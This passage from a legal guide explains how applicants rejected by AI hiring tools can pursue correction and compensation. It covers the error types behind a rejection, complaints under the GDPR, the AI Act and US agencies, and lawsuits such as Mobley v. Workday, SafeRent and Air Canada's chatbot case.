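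The code's closest provision to a route for correcting errors is in its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models. It suggests that providers tell users and other third parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes some breaches of fundamental rights, so a pattern of discriminatory rejections might qualify, but one low score is unlikely to. A provider can also sign some chapters of the code and not others.

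This difference has a practical explanation. A rightsholder can identify a particular book or website, and the provider controls what it collects for training. A rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model, the instructions or the cut-off, so a provider with thousands of business customers would receive many complaints that only those customers could resolve. The provider could reduce that burden by accepting only complaints about errors that a platform has already investigated and reproduced.

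### Which company can fix which error

The applicant's request is more likely to succeed if it asks for something the recipient can do.

| Error | Example | Who can fix it | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | A background file lists somebody else's dismissal | The data supplier, while the employer can correct only its own copy | Nobody, though it also protects this person's other applications |
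| Parsing fault | The software drops the payroll certificate | The platform | Everyone whose CV has the same layout |
| Unsuitable cut-off | The employer rejects good applicants who score below 70 | The employer | Later applicants to this employer |
| Faulty instructions | The platform tells the model to prefer "continuous relevant experience" | The platform | Applicants to every employer that uses those instructions |
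| Bias in the model | The new version takes eight points off for a career gap | The model provider, while the platform can reduce the effect | Potentially everyone whom the model assesses |

A parsing fault is the most promising error to pursue upstream. The applicant can prove it by comparing the uploaded CV with the extracted text, and the platform can fix it without the model provider. The platform should also look for other cases. If 3% of CVs have a two-column layout that the software misreads, about 60 of the 2,000 payroll applicants were affected. Correcting one record by hand would leave the others with scores based on incomplete CVs.

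The employer can change the cut-off in minutes, but this is a crude fix for a fault elsewhere. Lowering it from 70 to 62 would let through people with career gaps whom the new model marked down, along with everyone else who scored between 62 and 69.

Bias in the model is the hardest error to correct. The platform can instruct the model to ignore career gaps, or remove employment dates before sending the CV, and then test whether the scores change. Suppose the new instruction reduces the penalty for a gap from eight points to three. The payroll applicant, who would score 72 without the penalty, now gets 69 and still fails. Removing the dates might eliminate the penalty, but the model could no longer distinguish someone who last ran a payroll in 2025 from someone who last ran one in 2005.

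Only the model provider can change the model, and it would have to check that the change does not make the model worse at other tasks. The provider is more likely to make a change for a platform that can show the same eight-point drop across several hundred pairs of CVs than for one applicant with one score. The platform can produce that evidence by testing the model through the ordinary paid interface, but the applicant has no clear right to make the platform run the test.

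## Complaining to a regulator

A regulator may be able to make the platform test how its model treats career gaps, which the applicant cannot do. Depending on its powers, a regulator can also demand documents from several firms, order a change to the system, and act for all 1,700 people whose applications nobody read, including those who never complained. But the regulator, not the applicant, decides what to investigate and how far to take the case, and it usually cannot award money.

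| Route | Who may complain | Firms within reach | What the complainant is owed | Money for the complainant? | Time limit for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (GDPR) | The applicant, or a non-profit acting for them | Employer and platform, and the model provider for its own duties | An investigation, news within three months, and a decision they can challenge in court | No | None yet |
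| Market surveillance authority (AI Act) | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Platform and employer | Consideration of the complaint | No | None |
| EU AI Office (AI Act) | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Mainly firms that make both the model and the system | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside its remit | No | None |
| National equality body | Depends on the country | Mainly the employer | Depends on the country | In some countries | Depends on the country |
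| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | The applicant | Employer, and perhaps the platform | An investigation, or a letter permitting a lawsuit | Through a settlement or lawsuit | None, but the applicant can ask for the letter after 180 days |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | Anyone | Businesses and their service providers | A written reply to a sworn complaint | No | None |
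| Colorado Attorney General | Anyone | The organisation using the tool | No individual decision | Not directly | None |

### Data protection authorities

Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to the data protection authority where they live, where they work or where the breach happened. Under Article 58, the authority can demand information from controllers and processors, enter their premises and order them to comply. In the payroll case, it could obtain the platform's logs and its instructions to the model, then order the employer to have a person read the 1,700 applications.

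A complainant can insist that a regulator investigate, but not that it impose a punishment. The Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024) describes the case of TR, a German savings bank customer who learned by chance that an employee had repeatedly looked at TR's data without permission. TR complained to Hesse's data protection authority in July 2020. The authority questioned the bank, noted that the bank had disciplined the employee, asked it to keep its access logs for longer than three months, and closed the case in under six weeks without a sanction. TR went to court to demand action, including a fine.

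Four years after the complaint, the Court of Justice ruled that an authority must investigate with due diligence and respond appropriately to any breach, but that TR had no right to have the firm fined. In exceptional cases the authority may take no corrective measure, if the firm has already remedied the breach and ensured that it will comply in future. The payroll employer might try to use this exception by switching off the cut-off as soon as it hears of the complaint. The applicant should therefore state in the complaint that nobody has read the original application, which would still need correcting after the cut-off was switched off.

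Some data protection authorities used to treat complaints as little more than petitions, according to *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs* by noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national courts must be able to review an authority's binding decisions in full. Article 78 of the GDPR also lets the applicant sue an authority that fails to handle the complaint or gives no update within three months. UK law requires less of the regulator. In *Delo* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the ICO need not reach a firm conclusion on every complaint.

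Article 80 lets the applicant authorise a non-profit organisation, such as a digital rights group, to complain for them. Member states may also allow such groups to complain without anyone's authorisation. A group that compares letters from ten rejected applicants can give the authority evidence of a pattern, which one person's file would not contain.

Cross-border cases are slower because the authority in the firm's home country normally takes the lead. The EU has adopted a regulation that sets deadlines for these cases. The local authority has six weeks to pass the complaint on, and the lead authority has another six to accept it. A draft decision must follow within 12 months in simple cases and 15 in others, and complex cases can be extended by 12 months. The applicant could wait about two and a half years for a draft. A late decision remains valid, but a court must take the missed deadline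 into account if the applicant sues the authority for inaction.

The regulation also lets an authority close a complaint about access or another personal right once the firm has ended the alleged breach. If the employer sends the missing score, the applicant has four weeks to object that something else is still outstanding. Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* notes that the new rules cover only cases that begin after 2 April 2027 and exclude purely domestic complaints. A complaint against a logistics company that operates in one country would usually be domestic, even if its platform is based elsewhere.

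### The Foodinho decisions

An authority can also start a case itself. In 2022 a courier in Italy died in a road accident while delivering for Foodinho, part of the delivery group Glovo. ID Tech's *Finding GDPR Violations, Italian Regulator Preemptively Prohibits Firm’s Use of Facial Recognition* reports that the courier's account was then deactivated, which prompted an investigation. Italy's data protection authority sent a specialist unit of the financial police to inspect the company in December 2022 and again in February and March 2023, with powers to demand documents and search databases (Garante Privacy, 2024). Another inspection followed that July, after someone reported how the couriers' app used their data.

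Italy's privacy authority found that Foodinho used automated systems to rate couriers and allocate shifts without letting them obtain human intervention or contest the results, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. Couriers whose accounts the company blocked received only standard messages. In November 2024, 23 months after the first inspection, the authority fined Foodinho €5 million and banned it from using facial recognition to check couriers' identities. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* puts the number of couriers affected at more than 35,000. The fine, roughly €143 per courier, goes to the state.

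This was Foodinho's second fine. Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023) records that the first, in 2021, was partly for having no procedure for human intervention. The authority found the same fault three years later, so the first fine had not fixed the problem for couriers.

The investigation uncovered firms that no courier could have named in an access request. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* reports that an analysis of network traffic showed the app was sending couriers' movements to undisclosed third parties. Foodinho had probably never run such an analysis itself. Glovo supplies the app to its national subsidiaries, but the Italian authority fined only the Italian one. Authorities in other countries can use the Italian authority's findings but do not have to.

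### Complaints under the AI Act

The AI Act lets more people complain but guarantees them less. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems against the Act. Companies and associations can complain too, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* points out, so a trade union could do so in its own name. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The provision sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

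The authority can access a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and can impose corrective measures and penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

Several countries may have nobody to receive the complaint. Governments had until August 2025 to choose their authorities. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, nine countries had designated both the market surveillance authority and the separate authority that oversees testing bodies. Another twelve had done so only in part, and six had designated neither.

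Even a completed designation can leave gaps. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because of a law that took effect in August 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not settled who would supervise the Act's transparency rules, because a bill on supervision lapsed when an election was called. Johan Busse, who chairs the country's Data Ethics Council, said that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The two accounts can both be right if the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act that applied at the time.

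Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, access to AI Act documents. All 27 member states have named these bodies. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, they obtain the documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the platform or employer for them if necessary. In a country that still has no such authority, an equality body cannot obtain documents this way, but it can use whatever powers national discrimination law gives it against the employer.

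The payroll applicant also faces a timing problem, because the duties for recruitment systems start in December 2027 and will not cover most systems already in use. Until then, a complaint under Article 85 is more promising if it concerns a practice the Act already bans. For example, an employer that uses software to infer candidates' emotions from video interviews may be breaking a ban that has applied since February 2025.

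### When the complaint belongs in Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office has sole charge of some AI systems, including most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms. The payroll platform uses another company's model, so a national authority is responsible for the platform. If the model provider sold its own recruitment tool, complaints about that tool would normally go to the AI Office.

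A single rejection can fall under both regulators. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists LinkedIn as a very large platform, so the AI Office would supervise LinkedIn as the provider of a candidate-ranking tool built into its site, but not an unrelated employer that used the tool. A candidate who objected to both the ranking and how the employer used it would have to complain twice.

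Individuals can complain through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. It requires the complainant's name, the country and a detailed description, and the AI Office can forward the complaint to a national authority if the complainant agrees. For systems it supervises, the office can inspect premises, order a firm to preserve its records, and impose penalties, payable to the EU budget, of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the firm fails to comply.

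None of this lets the applicant complain about the model itself. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that the channel for such complaints is open only to firms that build on someone else's model. The payroll platform could use it if the model provider withheld information that the Act requires. It might hesitate, because the firm complained about can see the file, according to PPC Land, and few small platforms will want a dispute with a supplier they depend on.

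### The federal retreat in the United States

The payroll applicant's best discrimination argument is disparate impact, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. If 12% of female applicants and 3% of male applicants have long career gaps, a penalty for gaps affects women four times as often. Nobody has to prove that the employer or platform intended this.

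Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) traces the change. On 27 January 2025, the EEOC, which handles complaints of job discrimination, removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. That April, an executive order made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. By then, the EEOC had told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact.

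Chang emphasises that Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, has not changed. It still prohibits hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and an executive order cannot repeal it. The applicant should still file with the EEOC, because Title VII requires this before a lawsuit. The deadline is normally 180 days, or 300 where a state agency enforces a similar law.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about loans to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond. A complaint can be enough to correct a wrong record. In November 2025 the bureau moved in the same direction as the EEOC on discrimination by proposing to remove disparate impact from its fair lending rule, so a borrower who wants to rely on statistics to show discrimination should check the rule's current wording.

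States can fill part of the gap. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that included discriminatory effects of its AI lending model. California's privacy agency and attorney general will both enforce the state's rules on automated decisions from January 2027. The agency can fine service providers as well as the businesses that hire them, so it could fine the recruitment platform. Colorado's attorney general will be the only enforcer of that state's new law and has signalled that enforcement will start cautiously. An applicant in either state can still complain about a refused review, but the regulator is unlikely to act as their lawyer.

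### How Rite Aid's suppliers came into the order

A regulator can sometimes reach a supplier through its customer. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from outside suppliers in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent customers, and that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy.

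The FTC's December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell the third parties that had received the images to do the same. Customers received no compensation through the order.

A similar order could make the payroll employer tell its platform to delete unlawful scores and any scoring model trained on them. It would have little effect on a general-purpose model that was not trained on those CVs. The FTC may also be less willing to issue such orders now. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the government had called for a review of orders that might burden AI.

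### Where jurisdiction runs out

A data protection authority can investigate a processor, but it can enforce only the duties the processor has. A model provider that only scores CVs on the platform's instructions does not owe the applicant a human review or an explanation, so the authority has to direct any order for either to the employer.

A second obstacle is that the model provider may be outside the EU. A provider with no office there does not come directly under the GDPR just because a European employer uses it, so the employer and platform must bind it by contract. Large US providers often serve European customers through Irish companies, which the Irish authority can investigate, but a smaller provider may have no European presence.

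Even a clear ruling may be hard to enforce abroad. The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, €30.5 million in 2024, after Italy, Greece and France had each fined it €20 million. Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In the payroll case, the authority can more easily act against the employer, by ordering it to stop sending CVs to the foreign provider. The platform would then have to find another model or lose the customer.

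### Choosing a route

For the payroll applicant in the EU, the data protection authority is the best place to start. It has powers over both the employer and the platform, the rules it enforces already apply, and it must give an answer. Other problems call for other bodies:

- **The employer ignored the request for data or the appeal.** Complain to the data protection authority about the employer. Attach the timeline and each firm's replies, and ask the authority to secure the platform's logs before the platform deletes them.
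- **The platform used the CV for its own purposes.** Make a separate complaint about the platform as a controller. The local authority will forward it if another country's authority has the lead.
- **The score seems to disadvantage women, disabled people or another protected group.** In the EU, contact the national equality body. In the US, file with the EEOC and ask the state's civil rights agency about its own procedure, which may be more receptive to a claim about disparate impact.
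- **The employer used a practice that the AI Act bans.** Complain to the market surveillance authority, and also to the data protection authority if the first does not yet exist.
- **The fault seems to lie in the model.** Send the evidence to the platform and ask it to raise the matter with the model provider, since only the platform can use the Commission's channel for complaints about models.

A complaint to a data protection authority, like an appeal to the employer, does not normally pause the deadline for filing a lawsuit, so an applicant who waits for the regulator's decision could miss the chance to sue for compensation.

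## Suing for damages

A lawsuit is the applicant's main way to get money. The applicant must choose a defendant, show that it broke a law that individuals can enforce, and prove that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. Proving the loss is difficult in hiring, because a wrongly rejected applicant usually lost a chance of the job rather than the job itself. Suppose the payroll job pays €40,000 a year, and the applicant would have been the 31st person interviewed, with the same prospects as the other 30. A 1-in-31 chance of one year's pay is worth about €1,290. Some countries' courts compensate lost chances in this way, while others award nothing unless the person would probably have got the job.

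### The employer answers for its software

An employer is unlikely to escape liability just by blaming its software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the discount, and was refused.

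Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

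Moffatt won without finding out who had built the chatbot. But a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this one concerned a customer who spent money because of a false statement. The payroll applicant did not rely on any statement from the employer's software. *Moffatt* therefore helps the applicant rebut an employer that blames its software, but the applicant must still identify a law that the rejection broke.

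The claim will often rest on discrimination law. If long career gaps are more common among women, giving applicants lower scores for them may be indirect sex discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a judge may count an employer's complete refusal to provide information as one sign of discrimination. An employer that refuses to disclose the score runs a similar risk of having its refusal counted against it.

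In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court let national law cap compensation at three months' pay for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, as long as the employer has to prove they would not have got it. The cap cannot apply to the person who would have been hired. On a salary of €40,000 a year, the cap would be €10,000, well above the value of a one-in-31 chance.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the platform, Workday, instead. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs from 2017 onwards with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every application failed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. Hewlett Packard rejected him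 for a job whose requirements, he alleged, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 and did not sue any of the employers. Suing Workday, which the judge later called the "common denominator", let him use all of his rejections as evidence, rather than the single rejection he would have had against one employer.

US discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and do not mention software companies. In January 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it did not show that Workday fitted any category the statutes cover, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case. The court let Mobley try again, and he argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an "indirect employer" that interfered with people's access to jobs.

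Judge Rita Lin ruled on the new complaint on 12 July 2024. She rejected the first argument because an employment agency finds candidates for employers, whereas Mobley had found the adverts himself. She accepted the second, so she did not need to decide the third.

On agency, the judge started with the statutes, which define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeal courts elsewhere in the United States had already held that an outside company can be liable as an agent if an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. One had applied this to a company that ran a pension scheme that paid women less. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional functions of an employer, and Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had handed them to its software. The judge saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading CVs.

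She also tested the opposite view with a hypothetical in which a software company deliberately sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the software company could not be liable either, nobody would be.

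Not every supplier is an agent under this ruling. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the maker of the spreadsheet nor the company whose email service delivers the rejections has taken part in the decision. Workday's software was different because, by Mobley's account, it recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than simply applying criteria the employer had set.

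The ruling let Mobley's claims of disparate impact continue but dismissed those of intentional discrimination. He had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but intentional discrimination requires more than knowledge. The dismissal limits the money at stake, because under Title VII people who prove only disparate impact can recover lost pay but not damages for distress or punitive damages. Courts have sometimes divided the pay for one vacancy among several people who might have filled it. If 40 people had an equal claim to one year's pay of $50,000, each would get $1,250.

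At this stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Workday's software had rejected him, or whether it had done so because of his race, age or disability. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, suggests another explanation for the 1:50 a.m. rejection. Unum may have set a simple minimum requirement that the software applied automatically. Workday's role would then have been closer to the spreadsheet maker's.

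### Can a company be the agent of someone who cannot control it?

In ordinary agency law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. An employer that rents a recruitment platform can't inspect the scoring rules or see how the platform applies them. The platform can therefore argue that it is an independent contractor, which the statutes do not cover.

Chang replies that agency requires a right to control, which an employer can have without using it. A lawyer is a client's agent even though the client does not direct the lawyer's professional judgment. An employer can switch off the platform's features, change their settings, check the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for an arrangement in which the employer keeps these powers but leaves the screening to the platform. The contract describes the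 platform as an independent contractor, but this does not settle the matter because courts look at the real relationship.

This is a good answer for the payroll employer, which set the cut-off and can switch off automatic rejection. It is weaker if the platform lets customers change almost nothing, because they are then left with little control beyond the right to cancel. Nearly every subscription contract includes that right, so treating it as enough control would make many ordinary suppliers agents. Chang deals with this problem by asking how much weight the software's output carries in the decision. It carries none if the platform only stores applications, but a great deal if the platform rejects people before anyone reads their applications or if recruiters almost never overrule its recommendations.

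Under the test, arguing about how much control its customers have can help Workday on one point and hurt it on another. The more control they have, the easier it is to show that Workday acts under their direction, but the harder it is to show that they handed over the decision. Workday has mostly stressed its customers' control, so the dispute now depends on what those customers actually did with its software.

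Chang also considers the objection that such liability would cripple companies that rent out software. Staffing agencies have faced such liability for decades and still exist, and Workday already negotiates with customers over who bears legal costs. California has written a similar rule into its employment regulations. Since October 2025, its definition of an agent has included anyone who performs a traditional employer function on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly", even through an automated system.

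### From one applicant to more than 15,000

Suing over one rejection would cost an applicant far more than they could recover, so it matters a great deal whether applicants can sue together. Federal age discrimination law lets people in similar positions opt in to a "collective". In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily approved one for people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its software had allegedly failed to recommend.

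The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that preliminary approval of the group requires only plausible allegations of a shared policy and has the sole effect of notifying people of the lawsuit. Workday can ask the court to break up the group later, when there is more evidence.

The order also describes Candidate Skills Match, a disputed feature that compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone, since its system cannot reject applicants without some participation by the employer. Judge Lin answered that software can take part in a decision without making it alone. If the ratings are biased, older applicants compete "on unequal footing" even when a recruiter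 makes the final decision. On that reasoning, the 270 payroll applicants whom a recruiter rejected could have a claim as well as the 1,700 whom nobody reviewed.

In July 2025 the judge added applicants assessed by HiredScore, a recruitment company that Workday had bought in 2024. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different technology, but she left that argument for the later stage. Chang reports that Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. Applicants still had to opt in, and Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers, lists the deadline as 7 March 2026.

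On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold the data from its own bias tests, which might have been the plaintiffs' best evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, explain that legal privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them. A platform that has its lawyers run its bias tests may therefore be able to keep the results from the people it scored, who must then pay for their own analysis.

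The next ruling, on 22 June 2026, went mostly in the plaintiffs' favour. They had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, although some of them lived in other states. Workday has its headquarters in California, and the plaintiffs alleged that it designed, ran and controlled the software from there. Judge Lin held that this was enough of a connection to the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also held that an agent is directly liable under the Act for its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that each employer broke the law too, which matters because no employer is a defendant.

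The judge also let one plaintiff argue that software can treat signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a reason to reject someone. A payroll applicant whose career gap was due to cancer treatment could make a similar argument. The judge dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either. Workday told the trade publication HR Dive that the allegations are false, that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers keep full control of hiring.

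The age claim could fail on a point of law, however strong the evidence. Two federal appeal courts, covering other parts of the country, have ruled that the age discrimination law allows employees, but not job applicants, to bring disparate-impact claims. Judge Lin disagrees. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the point immediately to the appeal court for her region, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the collective wins at trial, that court could therefore still overturn the result.

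### What the two sides now argue

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class action as well. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relies on Reuters, reports that they allege the software disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people. They argue that Workday trains the software on information about employers' existing staff, so it may repeat old biases. Workday disputes this.

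Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, one opposing the class action and the other asking the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises both. They contain Workday's arguments, and the court has not ruled on any of them:

- For the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that the disputed features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
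- Each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them, and its own recruiters decide whom to reject. Whether Workday acted as an agent would therefore have to be examined job by job.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
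- The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The point about the 112 employers proves less than it seems to, because most applications fail wherever people send them. By the plaintiffs' account, Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If biased software cut an older applicant's chances from one in 13 to one in 20, that person would still mostly report rejection or silence from both groups of employers. A useful comparison would measure how often similar people of different ages got interviews with the features on and with them off.

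Mobley's record can be judged against the same figures. If every application had a one-in-13 chance of success and the results were independent, about one person in 3,000 would fail 100 times in a row. But the results are not independent, because the same CV goes to each employer. The people who send 100 applications are also the ones who keep failing. So the record was a reasonable basis for letting the case continue, but it cannot show that age or race caused the rejections.

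Workday's lack-of-evidence argument is more serious. The applicants can't know whether a feature was switched on, and some of Workday's customers may not have kept records that would show it. The collective could therefore fail even if the fault behind the rejections is real, because its members cannot prove they belong to it. Judge Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

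Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik avoided some of these difficulties by suing Eightfold under credit reporting law instead.

### The SafeRent settlement

A company that supplied scores has already paid money in a housing case. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021. She had a reference from her landlord of 17 years and a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered part of the rent. The management company turned her down because her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, was below 443, and told her it did not accept appeals.

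Louis and others sued both SafeRent and the management company. They alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic tenants by relying on credit history and ignoring the value of vouchers. SafeRent answered that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal court let the central discrimination claims against SafeRent continue. The plaintiffs did not have to show that SafeRent was anyone's agent, because the Fair Housing Act's ban on making a home unavailable for discriminatory reasons is not limited to landlords.

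SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the agreement in November 2024. The company paid about $2.3 million, roughly half of it for the plaintiffs' legal fees. It also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with housing vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score. This helps future tenants throughout the country, which a payment from one landlord would not have done. But a settlement sets no precedent. *Louis* is also a less useful guide to hiring cases, because employment law is not worded as broadly.

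### Whether a claim can reach the model provider

The *Mobley* rulings concern Workday's own products, not those of a company that rented it a model. Chang discusses two related situations. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not the agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT a question, received false information about a radio host, and recognised within about an hour and a half that it was false. The court ruled for OpenAI because, according to Chang, the journalist still decided what to do with the answer.

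The payroll example falls between the two. The model provider runs the model itself, and nobody reads the score of 64 before it takes effect. Judge Lin's test depends on the function a supplier performs, and assessing applicants is a traditional function of employers. But the platform wrote the instructions and the employer set the cut-off. The provider must also have agreed to act for the employer, and it may not know the employer exists. If the provider's terms forbid automated hiring decisions without human review, it can argue that it refused to act for employers in this way.

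An applicant might argue that the provider is a "subagent", someone an agent appoints, with the principal's authority, to do part of the agent's work. An employer that approved the provider as a sub-processor has arguably given that authority. The words "directly or indirectly" in California's definition could also help. The claim looks weak against a company that sells a general-purpose model, and considerably stronger against one that sells a ready-made score for job applicants.

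A plaintiff may need only the provider's records. In a US lawsuit, a plaintiff can subpoena relevant documents from a company that is not a defendant. Test results for the new version of the model could help prove the case against the platform, and the plaintiff would not have to persuade a court that the provider is anyone's agent.

### Who pays a €5,000 claim under the GDPR

European data protection law deals with several defendants more directly. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. A controller involved in the processing is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions. If several firms are responsible for the same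 harm, each is liable to the applicant for the whole amount. A firm that pays in full can then recover the others' shares.

Suppose the employer had told the platform to hold applications scoring between 60 and 69 for a recruiter to review, but the platform's software rejected them anyway. The applicant asked for a human review, and the employer ignored the request. A court sets the applicant's loss at €5,000 and considers the employer 60% responsible and the platform 40%. The contract between the two firms caps the platform's liability to the employer at €1,200, the last twelve months' fees.

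| Whom the applicant sues | What the applicant gets | Employer's final cost | Platform's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, if the cap does not apply | €5,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 |
| Employer, if the cap applies | €5,000 | €3,800 | €1,200 |
| Platform | €5,000 | €3,000 | €2,000 |
| Platform, if the employer is insolvent | €5,000 | €0 | €5,000 |

The applicant gets €5,000 in every case, because a contract between two firms cannot reduce what they owe to someone who did not sign it. The cap affects only how the firms divide the cost. The Court of Justice has not decided whether a contract can limit the right to recover a share under Article 82, so the employer in the second row could challenge the cap. It would have good reason to do so if 40 applicants brought the same claim, because the platform's share would be €80,000 and a €1,200 cap would leave the employer to pay €78,800 of it.

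The model provider is not in the table because it did what the platform asked. If it had kept the CVs and trained a new model on them without permission, it would be liable for any harm this caused, but that claim would be separate from one about the lost job.

Winning as much as €5,000 is difficult. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, although the harm does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person. The Court held that feelings such as annoyance or fear can count as harm if the applicant proves them and shows that the breach caused them.

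Awards for such feelings tend to be small. In a 2024 case about leaked Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 might be appropriate for merely losing control of the data. A claim for thousands of euros would normally need proof of lost pay. The applicant would have to show that a recruiter who read the application would probably have invited them to interview, or at least that they lost a real chance. A successful appeal to the employer would be good evidence, even if it came too late to win back the job.

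### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would solve several of these problems, but not for someone who was refused a job or a loan. It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused their harm, but not that anybody was at fault.

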